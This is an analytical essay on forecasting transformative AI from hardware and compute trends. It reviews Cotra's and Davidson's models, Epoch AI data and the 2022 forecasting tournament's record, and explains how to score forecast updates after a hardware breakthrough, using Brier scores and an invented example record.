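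Some forecasters think hardware will hold AI back for a long time. In an essay for an Open Philanthropy contest, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) estimated a 0.4 percent chance that AGI would be cheap enough to replace most human labour by 2043. They got this figure by multiplying ten probabilities, the lowest of which was a 16 percent chance that AGI could do an hour of a person's work for under $25.

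Allyn-Feuer and Sanders consider the cost of running a model, which Cotra's calculation leaves out. They put the brain's computing speed at 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP/s. Even at the low end, matching one worker would take 100,000 H100s running at peak speed. At $2 an hour each, the chips would cost $200,000 an hour, which is 8,000 times the limit of $25 an hour. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders allow for at most about a hundredfold improvement over 15 years.

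That improvement is 36 percent a year, close to the ordinary baseline. So Allyn-Feuer and Sanders are pessimistic mainly about how much computation AGI needs, rather than how fast chips improve. A breakthrough that made it certain AGI could run cheaply would raise their estimate only to 2.5 percent (0.4 ÷ 0.16), because the other nine conditions would still have to hold.

Vladimir Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* implies that hardware progress will matter more over time. He estimated that the computing power of the largest training systems was growing 3.55-fold a year, mostly because companies were spending more. Continuing that trend would require a $140 billion system in 2028, which he thought was just about plausible, and a $770 billion system in 2030, which he thought was implausible unless AI had become far more capable by then. Once spending levels off, growth would fall to 1.4-fold a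 year, the rate at which price-performance improves. Repeating the 2,000-fold increase between 2022 and 2028 would then take until about 2050.

In the discussion that followed, Nesov accepted about 10 percent a year as the long-run average growth in spending, though he expected a slump in the early 2030s and then faster growth from a lower level. This average raises total growth to around 1.55-fold a year and moves the 2050 date to 2045. At that rate, a threefold hardware gain would save 2.5 years. He also calculated that if competition eliminated chipmakers' profit margins, which make up at most 60 percent of the cost of a training system, this would save 2.8 of the 22 years, almost as much as a threefold breakthrough would at the same growth rate.

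One commenter questioned whether hardware would keep improving 1.4-fold a year, since chipmakers whose sales had stopped growing would also stop increasing their research budgets. Nesov agreed that the slowdown would be worse if price-performance stalled. For a forecaster who shares this worry, a new transistor matters mostly as evidence that hardware can keep improving at that rate.

Epoch AI also expects growth to slow because larger projects take longer to build. Buying GPUs takes about half a year, building a data centre takes one to two years, and building a leading-edge chip factory takes four to five. Epoch AI's best guess is that each tenfold increase in computing capacity adds about a year between planning a project and using it. If the trend continued without these delays, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. With them, it would have one around 2035. The delay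 could be much shorter, since xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days.

Better chips might avoid part of this delay. Epoch AI's estimates depend on how much a company invests, and a chip with three times the price-performance provides the same computation at a third of the cost. On a logarithmic scale, that is about half of a tenfold difference, so it might save around half a year of construction. A chip that needs its own factory would lose that advantage.

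In a comment on the comparison between Cotra's inputs and the tournament's, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project argued that hardware and spending matter far less than the training requirement. He said that changing only Cotra's distribution for the requirement to one he finds reasonable would give a median of about 2030. Hadshar agreed that the requirement matters more, but pointed out that hardware and spending still make a big difference to anyone who accepts Cotra's distribution. Using the tournament's inputs moves the model's median from about 2050 to about 2090, though slower growth in spending accounts for more of that shift than slower hardware progress.

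The date-shift formula supports Kokotajlo's view of the size of the effect. Davidson considers median requirements of both 10³⁶ and 10³¹ FLOP. At growth of 3.6-fold a year, this 100,000-fold difference moves the date by nine years, while a single threefold breakthrough moves it by ten months.

Uncertainty about how much compute is needed to train transformative AI is not a reason to ignore a new transistor, because a report of the transistor contains no information about that requirement. The requirement matters for the update mainly because it determines whether the hardware will arrive before transformative AI does. If a forecaster lowers the requirement from 10³⁶ to 10³¹ FLOP, the expected date may move so early that a device due in factories in 2040 no longer affects it.

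## How hardware forecasts have been judged after the fact

Researchers can now check several forecasts of the inputs to transformative AI, but not yet forecasts of when it will arrive. The rate of improvement Cotra forecast for hardware price-performance has held up well. Forecasters in a 2022 tournament did worse, predicting future prices higher than those chipmakers had already achieved. These results show how well people forecast a trend, but almost no records exist that could show whether anyone has improved a forecast by reacting to a hardware breakthrough.

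### The report card on Davidson's and Cotra's models

In 2025 John Crox replaced the growth rates in Tom Davidson's takeoff model with newer ones from Epoch AI. In Davidson's original settings, effective compute grew about 2.5-fold a year. Epoch's data implied about 12-fold, because each year training compute was growing four- to fivefold and algorithms were becoming about three times as efficient.

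Crox also lowered the model's compute requirement for full automation from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP. He guessed that the AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5 percent of AI research tasks. He then scaled up from the size of those systems, using the Davidson model's estimate of how much more effective compute it takes to get from 2.5 to 100 percent.

| Change to Davidson's model | Date of full economic automation |
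|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| Epoch's growth rates | Late 2034 |
| Lower compute requirement | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |

Full economic automation here means AI that could do all the work people were paid for in 2020. Crox's guess of 2.5 percent is much less certain than Epoch's growth rates, and he also tried values from 1 to 10 percent. His scenarios run from 2026 to 2035.

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2026), Scott Alexander applied Crox's comparison to Cotra's model. The table below follows his breakdown. The expected rates are Cotra's long-run rates, and the actual rates are Epoch's, with the number of chips as a proxy for spending. The last column shows how far the expected figure would fall behind the actual one in five years.

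| Input | Expected growth a year | Actual growth a year | Shortfall after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | 1.41-fold | 1.7-fold | 2.5-fold |
| FLOP per dollar | 1.32-fold | 1.4-fold | 1.3-fold |
| Length of training run | Left out | 1.5-fold | 7.6-fold |
| Training compute | 1.9-fold | 3.6-fold | 26-fold |
| Algorithms | 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold | 65-fold |
| Effective compute | 2.4-fold | 10.7-fold | 1,700-fold |

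Hardware price-performance was the most accurate input. It accounted for about 4 percent of the total error on a logarithmic scale, while algorithms accounted for more than half.

Alexander says that Cotra and Davidson expected AI to get 3.6 times better each year, but the rates they expected multiply to only 2.4, close to the 2.5 that Crox gives for Davidson's model. Alexander may have written 3.6 by mistake, since it is also the actual growth in training compute.

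However, the table's comparison of spending is unfair to Cotra, because her rate of 1.41-fold a year was for the period after 2025. Before that, she expected the cost of the largest training run to rise from at least $20 million at the end of 2020 to $1 billion in 2025, which is between 2.2- and 2.7-fold a year. Longer runs also cost more, so the money spent on a run grew by 1.7 × 1.5, or about 2.6-fold a year. Cotra therefore forecast the growth in spending well too, and her only large error was on algorithms.

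Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress on a paper by Hernandez and Brown, which found that the best image classification model of 2019 needed 44 times less computation than a 2012 model to reach the same accuracy, an improvement of about 1.7-fold a year. She lowered this to around 1.3-fold because she expected slower progress on a broad goal like transformative AI than on a narrow test. Alexander attributes the error to progress being much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, since matching a 2012 image classifier had become an easy task. Cotra had warned that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model.

 

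The actual figure of 3.0 is also less certain than the others, because nobody can count algorithmic progress the way they count chips. Some critics think Epoch's method overstates this progress, and Crox used 1.5-fold a year in his most conservative scenario.

A simple calculation shows how much each error shifts the forecast date of transformative AI. GPT-3 took about 10²³ FLOP to train in 2020. Suppose transformative AI needs 10³⁴ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, the middle of Cotra's three neural network anchors, without her limits on spending and algorithmic progress.

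| Rates corrected | Growth in effective compute | Year that 10³⁴ FLOP is reached |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4-fold | 2049 |
| FLOP per dollar only | 2.6-fold | 2047 |
| Algorithms only | 5.6-fold | 2035 |
| All | 10.7-fold | 2031 |

A perfect hardware forecast would have moved the date by two years, and a perfect algorithm forecast by 14.

This roughly supports Alexander's claim that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought Cotra very close to today's forecasts. But Crox's results don't support his other claim, that Davidson's model gives 2030 with Epoch's numbers. With Epoch's growth rates alone, the model gave late 2034. The date moved before 2030 only when the lower compute requirement was added, which fits Kokotajlo's view that the requirement matters more than hardware or spending.

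### Whether Cotra's method deserves the credit

Alexander thinks Cotra's model was right about nearly everything except one input. Critics have replied that this is too generous, because a forecast should be judged by its answer, and the model's was wrong.

Alexander argues that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, so removing them barely changes the result. The critics answer that an absurd anchor is a sign of a bad procedure even if another absurd anchor offsets it. The evolution anchor, for instance, consists mostly of computation by nematode worms. Multiplying several rough guesses can work well when each is only slightly wrong. Five independent guesses that are each off by a factor of two typically give an answer that is off by a factor of 2^√5, or about 4.7. But if one guess has no connection to reality, the result is unreliable even when the others are accurate.

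The critics also credit much of the recent progress to test-time compute, which means letting a model reason for longer before it answers. They say that GPT-5 probably used at most about ten times GPT-4's training compute, whereas earlier generations had each used about 100 times as much as the one before. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, had predicted that new methods would make calculations like Cotra's obsolete, but Alexander considers test-time compute too small a change to count as one. One commenter agreed with Alexander, arguing that long reasoning soon costs more than hiring a person.

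The critics are right that correcting a forecast afterwards is easier than making it. Alexander knew which input had failed, and in 2020 Cotra's model gave only about an 8 percent chance that the necessary compute would be affordable by 2030. But Alexander and his critics both judge her 2050 median against current forecasts, which could also be wrong. The growth rates are a better test because Epoch has measured them, and Cotra predicted those for hardware well.

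Early critics of Cotra's model concentrated on hardware. The blogger nostalgebraist argued that the model was little more than an assumption that Moore's law would continue, and mentioned its weak forecast of algorithmic progress almost as an aside. Alexander concludes that Moore's law hardly mattered, since AGI seems likely to arrive before chips stop improving. Marius Hobbhahn, who helped build the GPU limit model, came closer to identifying the problem, because he expected faster algorithmic progress. Like Barnett, he also objected to Cotra's use of fixed values.

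### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters (people with proven forecasting records). Hadshar derived several of Cotra's inputs from the superforecasters' answers, although none of the questions was directly about those inputs. About 30 superforecasters answered each of the relevant questions.

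| Input | Tournament median | Tournament range | Cotra | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | 7 × 10¹⁷ (2024) | 3.6 × 10¹⁷ to 1.5 × 10¹⁸ | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ (2025) | 4.2 × 10¹⁸ |
| Years for the price of compute to halve | 4.1 | 2.6 to 7.5 | 2.5 | About 2 so far |
| Cost of the largest training run | $35 million (2024) | $10 million to $70 million | $1 billion (2025) | About $400 million |
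| Years for that cost to double | 8.4 | 6.7 to 11.2 | 2.5 | Under 1 so far |

Cotra's first figure is from her 2022 revision. The later estimates of FLOP per dollar and training cost come from Epoch AI. The $400 million figure is for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025 and presumably trained mostly in 2024.

The best available price-performance was six times the tournament's median forecast and almost three times its most optimistic one. The forecasts were too low mainly because they relied on old data. On one team, five of the eight forecasters used an outdated Wikipedia article and so predicted worse prices for future years than were already available.

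The bad starting point also affects the long-run forecast. A halving time of 4.1 years implies an 81-fold improvement between 2024 and 2050, to 5.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per dollar. If hardware started at 4.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar in 2024 and improved by 40 percent a year, it would pass that level around 2032. A forecaster who corrected the 2024 figure but kept the 2050 one would be predicting a halving time of almost seven years.

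The tournament's spending forecast was worse. GPT-4 cost about $50 million to train in 2022, so the largest run had probably passed the median forecast for 2024 before the tournament ended, although the forecasters couldn't have known this. By the end of 2024, the median was too low by a factor of about 11, while Cotra's forecast of $1 billion was too high by a factor of 2.5.

When Hadshar put the tournament's inputs into Cotra's model, the median date moved from about 2050 to about 2090, and the chance of having enough compute by 2050 fell from 46 to 20 percent. The most optimistic inputs gave about 2065, and the most pessimistic a date after 2100. Since both 2024 starting values were far too low, the 2090 date deserves little weight. The superforecasters, by contrast, thought transformative AI was even less likely than their inputs implied. Those inputs implied a 35 percent chance by 2070,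 but when the organisers asked them directly, defining transformative AI as global economic growth of more than 15 percent in a year, their median was 3.75 percent.

### What the forecasters expected from new hardware

The halving times of 2.5 and 4.1 years differed partly because the question left out some gains specific to AI chips. In the long run, the difference depended mostly on whether people expected a new technology to replace today's chips.

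The teams that expected lower prices cited optical, quantum and reversible computing, three-dimensional circuits and unforeseen advances. One team called optical neural networks the strongest reason to forecast very low prices. Another suggested that advanced AI might make computing cheaper. Some forecasters expected prices to resume their earlier, faster decline after a slow decade.

On the other side, forecasters pointed out that prices had fallen more slowly since 2010 and that chips were approaching physical limits. They thought designers would run out of ways to split work between processors, and that when silicon stopped improving, a new technology might not be ready or might be more expensive. Others worried about a war over Taiwan, scarce materials or weak demand for more efficient chips. One team expected improvements to shift from arithmetic to memory.

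The 2024 results can't settle the argument about new technologies, because none of those technologies had reached AI data centres on a scale that would affect prices. The worry about weak demand looks badly mistaken so far. The point about memory has held up better, because the newest chips' value for inference depends heavily on memory.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the same people's accuracy more broadly, across the 38 of 172 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters had given the actual outcomes on four AI benchmarks an average probability of 9.7 percent, while AI experts had given them 24.6 percent. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had thought 2.3 percent likely.

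The same forecasters erred in the other direction on new climate technologies, expecting faster progress than occurred. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024. The median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million tonnes and the median expert 0.60 million, which were 32 and 60 times the actual amount. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, against forecasts of $4.50 and $3.50 respectively. A new transistor is more like these technologies than like an AI benchmark, because it also needs factories, suppliers and falling costs before it has any effect.

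The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and experts did about equally well across all 38 questions. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but still didn't beat extending the trend. The simple rules did well partly because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events. Even so, a forecaster who departs from a hardware trend because of a news story should have a specific reason to expect to do better than the trend.

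Older forecasts about particular chip technologies have a mixed record. Insiders expected EUV years before it was ready, but the engineers who doubted that carbon nanotubes would be ready before 2025 were right. These few cases come from published histories, so they may not be typical.

Forecasts of AI based on computing speed have varied widely too. In 1988 Hans Moravec, a roboticist, compared the speed of computers with the number of operations the brain performs each second and predicted AGI by 2010. In 1999 he changed the date to 2040. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg used the same kind of comparison to predict AGI in the late 2020s.

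### Why scoring an update is different

Evaluators can score a trend forecast by comparing it with the outcome. To score an update, they need forecasts of the same quantity from before and after the news, so they can check whether the later one was closer.

Hardly any forecasters have published compute forecasts both before and after a hardware breakthrough. The LK-99 prediction markets tracked only the probability that the claimed superconductor was real. The closest example is Cotra's 2022 revision, which raised her figure for 2025 from 4 × 10¹⁷ to 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, partly because Nvidia had released the A100.

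Whether that revision was an improvement depends on how one measures FLOP per dollar. The second and third rows below use the illustrative H100 price of $2 an hour.

| Measure | FLOP per dollar | 2020 forecast | 2022 forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch's figure for the best GPU | 4.2 × 10¹⁸ | 10.5 times too low | 1.1 times too low |
| Rented H100 at 50% utilisation | 9 × 10¹⁷ | 2.3 times too low | 4.2 times too high |
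| Same, with a 2.5-fold discount for large buyers | 2.3 × 10¹⁸ | 5.6 times too low | 1.7 times too high |

The last row is closest to Cotra's method, and by that measure the revision was a clear improvement. But most of the change came from correcting price and utilisation rather than from the A100, so this is weak evidence about how well she reacts to new hardware.

Her change of the transformative AI date from 2050 to 2040 is even harder to score. If transformative AI arrives in 2032, 2040 will have been the better forecast, but moving the date earlier for a bad reason could have improved it just as much. If a forecaster's dates are generally too late, every piece of good hardware news will appear to improve them, including claims that turn out to be false. It is fairer to check whether the hardware did what the forecaster expected.

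For events that either happen or don't, the Brier score is a simple measure of error:

Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster raises the chance that a device reaches production by 2035 from 20 to 25 percent. The score improves from 0.64 to 0.56 if the device reaches production by then, and worsens from 0.04 to 0.06 if it doesn't. If the true probability is 25 percent, the change improves the score by 0.0025 on average, which is the square of the 0.05 increase.

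Luck easily hides an improvement this small. The number of independent updates needed before the average improvement exceeds two standard errors is

16 × p × (1 − p) ÷ (change in probability)²

where p is the new probability, assumed to be correct. For a change from 20 to 25 percent, that is 1,200 updates. For a change from 20 to 60 percent, it is 24. No forecaster will see 1,200 hardware breakthroughs, so small updates to a distant date are practically impossible to score. Forecasters can learn faster from the steps in between, such as whether a device reaches production and how much it improves a whole system.

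### A record that can be scored

The forecaster should write down the entry on the day of the update and define each quantity precisely enough that someone else could look up the answer. In an invented example, a chipmaker demonstrates an accelerator that it says is three times as fast as current ones at the same price.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Date | 12 October 2026 |
| Claim | Three times the 16-bit speed of current accelerators at the same price |
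| Chance that the claim is genuine | 95% |
| Chance of volume production by the end of 2029, if genuine | 60% |
| Expected gain in FLOP per dollar for whole systems | 2-fold |
| Most likely production year | 2029 |
| Chance of volume production by the end of 2029 | Before: 30%. After: 57% |
| FLOP per dollar in 2030, with 2026 as 1 | Before: 3.84. After: 4.64 |
| Median date for transformative AI | Before: July 2040. After: May 2040 |
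| Review date | 31 December 2030 |

The forecast that FLOP per dollar would grow 3.84-fold comes from growth of 40 percent a year for four years. It includes a 30 percent chance of the accelerator, because the forecaster knew the company was working on one. A 30 percent chance of doubling FLOP per dollar multiplies the average by 1.3, so without the accelerator the forecast would be 3.84 ÷ 1.3, or 2.95. With a 57 percent chance of the accelerator, the forecast is 2.95 × 1.57, or 4.64. If effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, the difference between 3.84 and 4.64 equals about two months of that growth.

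Suppose that at the review date the accelerator has been in volume production since 2029, customers have measured a 1.3-fold gain for whole systems, and FLOP per dollar has reached 4.1. The error in the FLOP-per-dollar forecast is the difference between the logarithms of the forecast and the outcome.

| Prediction | Outcome | Error before the update | Error after the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume production by the end of 2029 | Yes | 0.49 | 0.18 |
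| FLOP per dollar in 2030 | 4.1 | 0.07 | 0.12 |

The update made the production forecast more accurate and the compute forecast less accurate. The forecaster was right to take the chipmaker seriously, but overestimated how much of the chip's speed would carry over to whole systems. With several entries like this one, the forecaster could check whether system gains regularly fall short of expectations and, if so, lower future estimates.

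The FLOP per dollar result also includes progress unrelated to the accelerator. Dividing 4.1 by the measured gain of 1.3 gives 3.15 for other improvements, slightly more than the 2.95 the forecaster expected. The forecaster needed the customers' measurement to separate an error about the new chip from an error in the baseline.

The record should also include announcements that didn't change the forecast. A forecaster who records only the exciting ones can't tell whether the others deserved more attention, and has no base rate for judging the next claim.
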